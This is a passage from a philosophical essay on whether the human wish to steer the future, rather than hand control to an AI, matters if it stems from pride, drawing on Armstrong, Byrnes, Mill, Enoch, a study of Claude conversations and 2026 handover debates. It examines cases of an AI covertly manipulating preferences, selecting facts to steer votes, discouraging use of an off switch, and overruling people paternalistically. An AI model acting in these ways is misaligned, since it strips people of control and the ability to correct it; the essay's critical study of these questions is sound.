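It would be dishonest to tell everyone that their wish comes from pride. But researchers could ask each participant whether they object to the AI running the world, and whether they would object to a book of rules that ran it equally well. Participants who object only to the AI seem to mind coming second, and the researchers could truthfully tell some of them so. The rest of these participants would hear a more neutral fact, such as that people tend to prefer what they are used to. If both groups gave up the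 wish equally often, learning about their pride would not be what changed their minds.

The researchers would then ask separately whether participants still want humans to steer and whether they want to keep wanting it. Like Nielsen and Rehbeck, they could also ask beforehand whether participants mind being moved by pride. Half the participants could start from a world in which the AI already governs. Everyone could spend a week with material about the disease and life under the AI, presented in random order, and answer the same questions again a year later. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another wanted humans to steer, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

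The participants would still be giving up imaginary cures. A smaller test could use real but more modest benefits. For example, a housing cooperative could let an AI manage its repairs budget for a year, after the members had seen good evidence that it would fix more roofs. If they wanted control of the budget back despite that evidence, and still wanted it after a winter without leaks, that would be better evidence about the wish than any answer to a questionnaire.

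## The problem of an AI that works out what people want

A friend who knows you well might finish your crossword while you make the tea, writing in exactly the answers you would have reached. The answers are correct, but you wanted to find them yourself. The wish for humans to author their future can go unmet in the same way. It is a wish about who decides, so an AI that works out what people truly want and acts on its answer may violate the wish while trying to satisfy it.

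This can happen even when the answer is right. Suppose an AI simulates a hundred better-informed Ediths, finds that most of them want humans to steer, and steps back. Humans then govern only with the AI's permission, as they did when it chose the value of *w*, and next year's simulation may give the opposite result. If most of the simulated Ediths prefer the 1.0, the AI takes over with the agreement of simulated people only. An AI that only reports its findings leaves the decision with people, but they may react badly to the report.

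### "You're not the boss of me!"

Armstrong uses this playground phrase in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* for a paradox he thinks is very common in humans. An AI collects Maya's preferences, combines them and tells her the result. One of them is that nobody should tell her what she wants, so when she hears the result, she decides her values are something else. The AI takes this into account and announces a new result, which she also rejects. Her values depend partly on the announcement, so no result stays correct once the AI announces it.

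Armstrong isn't sure how to resolve this, or whether it is much of a problem. He suggests that if a person would disagree equally with any answer, the AI may as well ignore the disagreement. If she would disagree with some answers more than others, the AI can try to keep her disagreement low and trade it off against her other values.

With Maya's invented numbers, the human-led future scored 1.11 and the AI-led future 0.80. If her resentment at being told either verdict would lower its score by 0.3, the scores fall to 0.81 and 0.50, and the human-led future stays ahead by the same margin. Rory's scores were closer, at 0.76 for human steering and 0.80 for AI steering. Suppose his resentment would lower the AI score by 0.10 if he were told that he wants an AI in charge, but lower the human score by only 0.02 if he were told that he wants humans in charge. Human steering then scores 0.74 and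 AI steering 0.70, so his resentment changes which one scores higher.

The calculation for Maya, however, considers only two futures, and in both an AI has announced what she wants. People could instead hold a referendum in which the AI provides forecasts but doesn't say what the voters really want. Maya resents every verdict equally, but here she would have no verdict to resent, so human steering would score 1.11 again. If Edith objects equally to everything an AI tells her about her values, the most likely explanation is that she objects to the AI settling the matter. That objection is very close to the authorship wish, so an AI that ignored it would be ignoring the wish.

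Trading off the disagreement that varies has a different drawback. It rewards an AI for finding easy ways to avoid resentment. Rory might mind a takeover less if he heard about it after a bad week in parliament, and he would mind least if he never heard about it. The AI in the running case is honest and would tell him, but Armstrong's suggestion doesn't require it to.

Edith also doesn't have to be as contrary as the paradox assumes. A teenager may stop liking a band because his mother predicted he would like it, but a man can agree that his wife knows what he will order and still expect the waiter to ask him. Edith can accept the AI's description of her values and still want to make the decision herself. Her values don't change when the AI announces them, so for her there is no paradox. The AI can know what she wants, and it goes wrong only if it uses that knowledge to decide without asking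 her.

### Moving people toward the answer

An AI can also make its account of what a person wants accurate by changing the person. Armstrong considers a value whose future weight could end up very high or very low. Suppose the weight of Tom's authorship wish will settle at either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The AI reasonably uses the average, 0.5, but wherever Tom settles, it will be giving the wish a different weight than he does. If Tom also wants to agree with the AI's account of him, the AI has a reason to nudge him toward 0.5. Armstrong notes that this might not be possible, and that the person might find it dubious.

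He returned to the problem in his 2019 agenda. He thinks almost everyone has at least a weak preference for rejecting whatever values an AI computes for them. He compares this preference to a gratification, since people are objecting to how the AI imposed the result rather than to the result itself. One remedy would be to let people help construct the utility function, which should make them more willing to accept it. He adds that if the function seems pretty safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences toward it.

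A reader asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong answered that human preferences are inconsistent, so people who heard an AI's account of their true preferences would probably insist that the real ones were subtly different. One reply was that people could be allowed to rebel at times, and could change the function if they thought they wanted something else. They might eventually learn that being capricious with their AI did them little good, but if they found out it was manipulating them, they would rebel more and trust it less.

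The objection is sound, but it depends on people finding out about the manipulation. Manipulation violates the wish for humans to author their future even if nobody notices, just as secret steering by the AI would. Manipulation would also conflict with the utility function it was meant to protect. If human authorship has a weight of 0.55 in Maya's function, an AI that quietly adjusts Maya until she accepts the function is acting against one of the values in it.

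Letting people help is better, provided their help can change the result. Judging by Dietvorst and colleagues' findings on algorithms, an AI could probably win a lot of agreement by giving up very little control.

### Counsel and manipulation

Suppose an AI has advised Edith for ten years, and she now thinks that wanting humans to steer the future was childish and sincerely endorses handing over control. The AI may have taught her something, or it may have manipulated her. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that there may be no principled way to tell these apart.

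Byrnes wanted a reliable definition of manipulation because he is trying to design an AI with two kinds of motive. The first would make it want people to feel pleasure, and by itself might lead it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. The second, related to Approval Reward, would make it respect social norms and people's preferences. Byrnes worries that the first motive would slowly override the second, because the AI could shift the norms and preferences until people approved of the drips. A reliable definition of manipulation might prevent this.

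Byrnes says people ordinarily think a choice begins with the person who makes it and has no earlier cause. If Bob deceives you about what a button does and you press it, the choice seems to begin with Bob, so he has manipulated you. A hungry man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want food may even feel slightly controlled by the hormone. But every choice has earlier causes, so no choice begins with the person in this sense.

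According to Byrnes, much of the remaining difference between counsel and manipulation is approval. We tend to call an influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't. People who become good at changing what others want usually use the skill fully and think of themselves as inspiring. The approval also has to come before the influence, since a successfully brainwashed person will be delighted with the result.

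Byrnes looks for a better definition and finds problems with each candidate. As a stopgap, Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposed penalizing the AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits this would also discourage harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. An AI that tries to have little impact has a similar problem, because good advice can change a life as much as bad advice.

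A more promising idea is that the AI should inform people without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it because an AI can hardly explain something new and strange unless it cares whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want. He wants an AI to behave like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a better way to explain.

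He also doubts that an advanced AI would keep using the idea of manipulation, even if it started with one like ours. The better it could predict people, the less it would see them as the source of their choices. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether he is letting the rocks express themselves, and an AI might come to see voters in much the same way. A desire not to manipulate them would then do little to restrain it, because it could describe whatever it did as helpful advice.

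### Whether the authorship wish is confused too

Byrnes asks why he should want to avoid manipulation if the idea of it makes no sense, and he leaves the answer for another time. The same question arises about human authorship. If authorship means that the future begins with uncaused human choices, nobody has ever had it, and the people in the running case are giving up 0.3 for nothing.

The best reply is that people can author their future even if their choices have causes. Suppose a village votes to build a bridge. With enough letters and diaries, a historian could explain every vote, perhaps by last year's flood and an old quarrel. The villagers still decided the matter, because there would have been no bridge if most had voted against it. Frankfurt made a similar point about desires.

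Now suppose the surveyor wanted the contract and hid a cheaper route from the villagers. They still voted, but he chose what information they based their votes on. The honest vote and the rigged one both had causes, but only the rigged one had causes that somebody selected to produce the outcome. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes deception in a similar way, without mentioning free will. One party says false or partly true things that predictably mislead another, who then acts in a way that serves the first. Byrnes answered that this overlaps with definitions he had already considered, and he still doubts that any of them would help much in building an AI.

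The wish for authorship makes sense as long as the difference is real. Humans author their future to the extent that what happens depends on their decisions and nobody else has arranged those decisions. Some cases will be hard to classify, but people can reasonably want more authorship.

Accurate prediction still creates a problem. Suppose the AI knows a hundred true and relevant facts about the disease, life under an AI, and the history of self-government, but voters only have time to hear ten. The AI can foresee that one selection would produce a majority for steering and another a majority for a handover. When it chooses the facts it also chooses the result, whether it wants to or not, and it can predict the result of keeping quiet too.

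Voters could reduce this problem by choosing the topics themselves, or by having the AI settle on its ten facts before anyone asks it to forecast the vote. They would still be relying on the AI not to make a private forecast first. If Byrnes is right, it may be very hard to build a powerful AI that keeps caring about this. That would make human authorship hard to keep, but it wouldn't make the idea confused.

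### What people do when an AI will judge for them

People already ask AI systems what to value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, for signs that they might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The paper counts a value judgment as distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values. In its example, someone who cares about a forest talks to an AI about a plan to clear it and is pressured, without noticing, to put economic needs first.

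The researchers couldn't see anyone's values directly, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they measured how far users handed moral questions over to the AI. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a typical moderate case, a user asked the AI to tell them whether they were a good person. In severe cases, users handed over moral judgment systematically, for instance by saying that they trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. Over 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

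According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments, about 1 in 210 had moderate potential and about 1 in 70 had mild potential. At the severe rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 48,000 with severe potential.

The 7,883 moderate and severe cases were mostly about people's private lives. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude often answered with a confident verdict on someone's character, or told the user to end the relationship, without asking what the user valued. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, and few argued with it. Anthropic says that people were giving up their judgment voluntarily and that the AI wasn't overriding them.

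Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample of a user's value judgments actually becoming distorted. That is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because their method could detect a distortion only if the user expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted without her noticing would have had nothing to report. The study also doesn't show that Claude's verdicts were wrong. If Claude correctly told a woman that her partner was abusive, the conversation could still count as having potential for distortion.

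The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher approval than average. Approval fell below average where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, partly because regret was often one of the signs that they had. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

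These results are a reason to distrust endorsements people form while an AI is advising them. A thumbs up from Edith for her ten years of advice wouldn't show whether the AI had informed her or talked her out of her values. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Some people may want an AI's verdict on their marriage for the same reason that others want a priest's, and they haven't necessarily lost something by handing over the judgment.

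### Limits on how an AI may change people

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so somebody should govern how they do it. In its model, the state of the world and a person's beliefs and preferences change together at each step, in response to what the AI does and how its designers set up the interaction. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. One limit is that she should later be able to endorse how things went.

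Another limit concerns the total amount of influence. The paper compares the preferences we would expect a person to have with the AI to those we would expect under some baseline, such as very little intervention. If *d*ₜ is the distance between the two at time *t*, the AI must keep

*d*₀ + *d*₁ + … + *d*ₜ ≤ *B*, with each *d*ₜ ≤ *δ*

where *B* is a budget for the whole period and *δ* is a cap. Suppose the weight of Edith's authorship wish would drift from 0.95 to 0.90 over ten years without the AI's advice, but falls steadily to 0.60 with it. The gap grows by 0.03 a year. With a cap of 0.2, the AI breaks the limit in the seventh year, when the gap reaches 0.21. With a budget of 1, it breaks the limit in the eighth, when the yearly gaps add up to 1.08. The paper presents the cap as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but as written it limits how large the gap may be at any one time.

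This would stop an AI from talking people out of the authorship wish in an afternoon, but it would also stop the AI from changing their minds with good reasons, because the formula does not distinguish an honest account of the disease from a trick. It helps to also require that the AI not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which people's preferences depend, so that it could describe the disease but not exaggerate it. The AI could still use the surveyor's method of telling the truth selectively, unless the omissions led people to believe something false.

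The paper also requires the layers of a person's preferences, from passing urges to lasting values, to support one another. Rory would be more at peace with himself if he lost either his pride or his shame, so this requirement doesn't favor one over the other. Finally, the less certain an AI is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open. In the running case, that favors human steering as long as Edith might change her mind, because a handover would be hard to undo.

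The alternative to setting limits like these may be an AI that does almost nothing. The paper discusses work by Carroll and colleagues, who considered letting an AI act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. A handover would fail that test if even one possible Edith objected to it, and most other useful actions would fail too. *Constructive Alignment* would allow more, but it says that the baseline and the size of each limit are partly value judgments, and that an AI can only infer people's preferences because it can't observe them.

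So someone has to decide how far an AI may change people, and this is again a question about authorship. If the AI sets *B*, it decides how much it may alter the people it serves. If people set *B*, they will rely on their present preferences, and proud people may choose a very low number.

### When an endorsement is people's own

An endorsement that people form with an AI's help can still be theirs. This depends largely on who informed them, who gains from their conclusion, and whether they can later withdraw their endorsement. Applying these conditions doesn't require a perfect definition of manipulation.

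If everything Edith knows about the disease, the forecasts and her own pride comes from the AI that would take over, her endorsement of a handover counts for less than if she had also heard from people and systems that disagreed with that AI. Researchers can check much of the AI's influence. The AI can keep records of what it told her, and researchers can assign advisers with different aims to similar groups of people. If 70 percent of those with one adviser endorse a handover and only 40 percent of those with another do, the endorsement depends heavily on the adviser. It is harder to check what an adviser left out, because someone else has to know about it.

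It is fairly easy to find out which people gain, because shareholdings and contracts are on record. A company that owned the governing AI would profit from a handover, and ministers would keep their jobs if humans stayed in charge. An AI's own aims are much harder to establish, and training may have taught it to influence people in ways that nobody intended. For example, if users give higher ratings to an AI that makes their moral judgments for them, training on those ratings can encourage it to make more. Still, a gain doesn't prove manipulation, since surgeons earn money from operations that patients need.

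People can check whether a decision is reversible by reversing it. They could let an AI run the ports for a year, take them back for a month, and see whether the ships still arrive. It is harder to check whether people would still *want* to take back control, since an AI could leave the off switch working and persuade everyone never to touch it. As a precaution, people could spend some time without the AI's advice before they confirm an endorsement.

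Another approach is to ask people in advance which ways of changing their minds they would accept. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust the opinion they would then have. But advance consent isn't a guarantee. One of Byrnes's commenters points out that some people who agree to therapy later feel the therapist manipulated them.

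By these standards, Edith's original endorsement of human authorship does fairly well. Her pride grew over decades without anyone planning it, she has seen good evidence of where her wish came from, and she can change her mind next year. Her case would be closer to that of Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, if AI assistants had been telling her since she was seven that humans are special, because the companies behind them had found that customers who hear this keep their subscriptions longer. Her endorsement would still count for something, but there would be good reason to ask her again after a year without the flattery.

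## Whether people's right to decide makes the origin irrelevant

Some people think humans have the right to decide their own future, so an AI should leave the decision to them whether or not their wish to make it comes from pride, and whether or not they endorse that pride. In the same way, a polling clerk counts every ballot equally, whether the voter acted out of spite, copied his father or read every manifesto.

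### Living by one's commitments and having the final say

In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, the philosopher David Enoch (2022) describes autonomy as being part-author of one's own life story. He separates two values within it, non-alienation (living by one's own deep commitments) and sovereignty (having the final say).

Living by one's deep commitments and having the final say usually go together, but Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* gives a case where a person has the first without the second. Enoch is on a diet he cares about for the sake of his health and his family, and he is about to give in to a fancy dessert when his son takes it away. The son has brought Enoch's life closer to his deep commitments, but if Enoch insists on having the dessert, the son has also taken the final say from him.

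Enoch likes to think of deep commitments roughly as Frankfurt would, as ones that a person's higher-order attitudes endorse. So whether a person endorses a wish matters to non-alienation. Edith endorses her wish for humans to steer, so an AI that took over would leave her in a world at odds with one of her commitments. Rory is more like the dieter, with his proud wish as the dessert and his dislike of pride as the diet. An AI that took over might bring Rory's life closer to what he is committed to, as the son did. But if Rory had voted for human steering, the AI would still have overruled him.

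People's right to decide their future doesn't depend on whether they endorse their wish to decide it. Nora has never asked herself whether to keep wanting humans to be in charge, but after a takeover she could still complain that nobody asked her. A patient could make the same complaint if surgeons operated without her consent, even if she would have agreed. Many people who demand that humans stay in charge seem to be making this complaint. They object to losing the final say, and would object even if they had no settled view of their own motives.

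The origin of a preference can matter for non-alienation. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can have more food than they need. If injustice gave her this preference, he thinks, she isn't really the author of her life when she acts on it. He adds that stopping her might still violate her sovereignty. Edith's pride doesn't come from an injustice, as far as anyone knows. Even if it did, Enoch allows that a person can make such a preference her own by knowingly endorsing it, as Edith arguably has.

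Having both values isn't quite enough for authorship. In another of Enoch's examples, he keeps kosher but is tempted by the bacon in a cafeteria, so the owner puts it below eye level. Enoch could still easily take the bacon, and he keeps to his commitments by not taking it, but he does so largely because of where the owner put it. He compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by luck. Similarly, an AI might arrange a referendum so that people freely voted for what they were most deeply committed to. They would have the final say and a result that suited them, but the AI would deserve much of the credit.

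Enoch notes that people usually treat autonomy both as part of a good life and as a limit on what others may do. If having the final say is only part of a good life, an AI can weigh it against people's welfare and still take over. Treating it as a limit rules out that trade-off, and this is usually what people mean when they say the decision belongs to humans.

### Overruling people for their own good

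The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant." Overruling someone for her own good is paternalism, and the argument against it in the running case goes like this:

1. A competent adult has the final say over her own affairs, even if someone else would decide better.
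2. A person can be competent without having admirable motives.
3. Therefore, learning that an adult is acting from pride doesn't give anyone else the final say over her affairs.

Premise 2 fits how hospitals treat patients. A man who refuses a transfusion out of stubbornness has the same right to refuse as one who does so out of faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal autonomy that few people may ever reach. Basic autonomy protects people from paternalism. If that protection required ideal autonomy, almost anyone's relatives could take charge of them.

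An AI that overrules a person could claim to be applying only her own standards. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes overruling a person by standards within her own point of view, including those of her "ideal" self, from overruling her by standards outside it. If an AI took over because a better-informed Edith would want it to, it would be an internal paternalist. Edith may prefer it to an AI that cares only about the 1.0, but both would be paternalists.

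Mill's principle had an exception that should worry anyone who relies on it here. It excluded children and peoples he called barbarians, whom he thought a despot could legitimately govern for their improvement. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, thought this exception covered much of Asia. A sufficiently clever AI might think it covers all of humanity, and that the AI could therefore legitimately govern us for our improvement.

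The usual reply is that competence is a threshold. Someone who can understand a choice and its consequences gets to make it, and the arrival of a cleverer person doesn't change that. In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked why people of average intelligence may restrict the choices of people with mild intellectual disabilities if geniuses may not restrict the average. He pointed out that the threshold depends partly on how difficult a society makes ordinary life. If an economy run with AI became so complicated that nobody could follow a budget debate, people might fall below the threshold without becoming less clever. The people in the running case understand what they are choosing between, so they are still above the threshold.

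Premise 1 is a bigger problem, because it covers only a person's *own* affairs, and how to run the world isn't any one person's own affair. Edith has about one eight-billionth of the say in it. She might even have more control over her own life under the AI. Suppose a human parliament bans the only drug that helps her migraines, while the AI would let her take it. In that case, opposing paternalism toward individuals seems to favor the AI.

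Supporters of human steering need to defend it with a right that people hold together. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, soon to be the British prime minister, appealed to such a right in 1905 when he said good government could never substitute for self-government. Colonial rule was usually bad as well as foreign, so it is hard to know how much of our dislike of it comes from concern for sovereignty. But many people would agree with Campbell-Bannerman even about a well-run colony. Nobody thought India had to show its independence movement was free of national pride before the British were obliged to leave.

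### When other people bear the cost

In the running example, everyone wants humans to steer. Suppose instead that 70 percent of people do and 30 percent would accept the AI's offer. Imran is among the 30 percent, and he has the disease that will last forty years longer than it needs to.

It isn't obvious that the majority harms Imran, in Mill's sense, by turning down a ruler that would have cured him of an illness they didn't cause. Mill thought a person could harm others by doing nothing, but he wanted society to be much more cautious about forcing people to prevent harm than about stopping them from causing it.

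If the majority also stopped Imran from seeing an AI doctor, they would harm him and break their own principle, because his treatment is his own affair, however they feel about coming second. People who claim a right to decide should therefore let patients choose AI-led medicine. This doesn't require a handover, because treating a patient isn't governing. It would perhaps recover 0.1 of the missing 0.3, but not all of it, because some of the loss comes from research budgets and wars, which Imran can't opt out of.

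Mill's principle doesn't settle what to do about the remaining 0.2. It limits what a society may do to an individual, but every way of running a society imposes something on people who would have preferred another. Human steering imposes a slower cure on Imran, and a handover would impose the AI's rule on the seventy. The choice then depends on how heavy each burden is. If human steering scored 0.1 instead of 0.7, few people would think the majority had a right to insist on it. The majority probably loses its right to decide somewhere between those scores, but the pride doesn't affect where, just as the surgeon's pride didn't affect the patient's risk.

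As the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981, people can have a right to do something wrong, such as giving all their spare money to a racist party. Imran could accept that his neighbors were entitled to choose human steering and still tell them that they chose badly, and for a shabby reason. Their pride is relevant to that criticism, but it doesn't entitle an AI to overrule them.

Future people can't vote, including a girl who will be born in thirty years and die of the disease at nine. Most people would count a child's death as a serious cost of human steering, whichever child it was. They would count hers even though she would probably never have existed under the AI, since such a large change would affect who met whom and had children.

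Her brother, who survives the disease, objects instead to a permanent handover, because it would have taken away his say before he was born. If humans stay in control, his generation can make the choice again, though too late for his sister. So an AI can't simply act on behalf of future people against the proud people alive today, because some future people need the cure sooner, while a handover would take from others a decision they might have wanted to make.

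### Proud aristocrats

A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that groups often lose power as economies grow, and that this isn't always bad. The industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. The reader thinks humans could lose power to AI systems just as peacefully. The law would protect people's property, and they could live on it as retirees live on their savings. AI systems might also have interests of their own that deserve respect.

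An earl in 1830 might learn that pride is why he wants to govern his tenants, think it over, admit it, and be glad to be that sort of man. Frankfurt could agree that the wish is fully the earl's own. It still gives him no right to govern anyone, and few people today regret that earls lost that power. Endorsing a proud wish to rule gives Edith no authority either, so her right to a say must come from something else.

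But the earl ruled other people, while Edith wants humans to rule themselves. In that respect she is more like his tenants. When the aristocracy declined, power passed to a much larger group of citizens, including the earl's descendants. After a handover, no human would have a share in governing.

The analogy works better where humans govern other creatures, because pride gives Edith no more right to rule them than it gave the earl to rule his tenants. Humans decide what happens to pigs and whales, and they may one day decide what happens to digital minds that can suffer.

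Another reader doubted that the law would protect humans as it protected aristocrats, and pointed out that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. The running case avoids this doubt by assuming that the AI is safe, but anyone who cites the aristocrats to argue for a real handover has to address it.

### Giving the final say away

If people have a right to decide their future, they may also have a right to hand it to an AI permanently. Mill considered a similar question about individuals. He thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because freedom can't require that he "should be free not to be free." We usually leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this choice would end the man's liberty, so that reason no longer applies.

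Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery still applies to handing control to a benevolent AI if nobody can reverse the handover. Unlike a slave owner, the AI would govern people for their benefit, and they would live better than before, but the argument rests more on the contract being permanent than on how the owner behaves. It may even apply more strongly here, because a man who sells himself gives up only his own freedom, while humanity would also be giving up the freedom of people who aren't born yet. Humanity has no more right to do that than a parent has to sell a child's freedom.

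Refusing to let people give up control is awkward too. Suppose everyone on Earth, including Edith, wants the handover after years of honest debate, and the AI declines because, it says, humans must remain free. It would be overruling all of them about their own future. The law lets people make some irrevocable choices, such as becoming parents or being sterilized.

A temporary handover would avoid most of the difficulty. People could let the AI govern for ten years at a time and keep the ability to dismiss it, much as they do with governments now. An AI that respected their sovereignty could accept such an offer and refuse a permanent one. Little would be lost in the running case, because the AI could score 1.0 for as long as people kept renewing its term. The danger is that after fifty years people might no longer know how to run things themselves, which would make it very hard for them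 to use their right to dismiss the AI.

Mill was less careful about consent elsewhere in the same book. He condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should not forcibly intervene, because the women had entered into it voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill treats their consent as settling the question without asking about the conditions in which they gave it. Voters can also agree to a handover in bad conditions. Teslo quotes someone at a large AI lab who says a handover is not his preferred outcome, but that he can't see any other option once superintelligence arrives. If a majority voted for the AI for that reason, perhaps after losing their jobs to it, their consent would be like that of a tenant who rents the only apartment in town.

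### The 2026 dispute over handover

The people who argued over handover in November and December 2026 mostly appealed to outcomes, legitimacy or what people want. None relied on the idea that the wish for human control is authentic.

The case for handing decisions to AI is mainly about outcomes, as in the comparison with self-driving cars in Mills's Axios report of November 25. She also quotes a February interview in which Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. The writer Scott Alexander goes further in an essay that Teslo discusses. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. His proposal relies on human judgment only to check the AI at the start.

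Amodei answered the Axios report the day it appeared. According to Castro, he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. This is an argument about legitimacy and sovereignty, and it would apply to proud people as much as to humble ones. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build.

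People disagreed about whether Amodei meant his reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that it matches Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Amodei's sincerity doesn't affect whether his argument is good.

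Dean Ball's objection is harder to classify. In his October lecture, he said that people in the industry accept handover because they think it inevitable, not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson. He published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), where he says that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. He comes close to stating the authorship wish when he rejects the loss of human primacy, but his argument that the loss isn't inevitable is empirical. He says that someone who heard five or ten years ago what today's AI can do would have expected far more unemployment by now. He admits that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

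Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. He and Brockman followed with OpenAI's statement of November 30, which treats "humanity's control over its own future" as something to preserve, along with individual agency and freedom. They appeal mostly to sovereignty, but they also argue from outcomes when they say that building smarter AI is imperative. According to Mills, Altman told an interviewer that he wants people to have agency over the future. He presented this as his own wish, not as a finding about what everyone else wants.

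Teslo began with legitimacy, asking what democracy would mean after a handover and when most of humanity would have consented to one. Later in November she added evidence about what Americans want.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks a handover is "deeply unwanted" but that opposing it isn't a plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using well-behaved AI systems to keep dangerous ones in check, but Mowshowitz objects that this would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set. If Mowshowitz is right, the running case assumes too much in Edith's favor, because a stable future in which humans steer at 0.7 may not be available in practice to people who have already built the AI. They may have to exercise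 their right to decide earlier, when they choose what to build.

### What the polls asked

Williams calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the public and cites Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*. She reports a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults. In her wording:

- 68 percent want humans making all major decisions.
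- 67 percent view an AI-run future negatively.
- 59 percent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 58 percent would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

Only the first of these figures is directly about who decides. At least 9 percent of people must have wanted humans to make all major decisions but not rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, perhaps because they were unsure. Teslo says the survey asked about futures AI companies describe as success, so she takes the answers as a rejection of AI "gone right". But respondents may not have believed that it would go right. Someone who pictures a dishonest or incompetent AI can dislike an AI-run future without wanting humans to author their future.

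A survey of younger people found much more support for AI government. Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) describes a proposal under which most human lawmakers would lose their power and an advanced AI would decide most public policy. Among likely US voters aged 18 to 39, 41 percent supported it (21 percent strongly) and 49 percent opposed it. Beliefnet reports that the sample was 1,496 people and that 35 percent would let an AI control the world's largest militaries. The two surveys used different questions and age groups and were a year apart, so they don't contradict each other. Still, 41 percent is a lot of support for an idea described as extremely unpopular.

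Other polls are less relevant because they measure opinions about how fast AI should progress. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Someone can want slower progress because she is worried about her electricity bill, and have no opinion about who should decide humanity's future.

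Even a perfect poll wouldn't be a decision. Suppose each of the thirty households on a street privately wants the old lime tree gone. A tree surgeon who learned this would still have no right to cut it down, because the households haven't discussed it or agreed to anything. Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, but even if an AI found a private wish for human authorship in all eight billion people, humanity would not yet have decided. The same would be true if it found eight billion private wishes for a handover, which is a reason for it not to take over. Humans would meanwhile remain in charge by default, and that suits Edith better than Imran.
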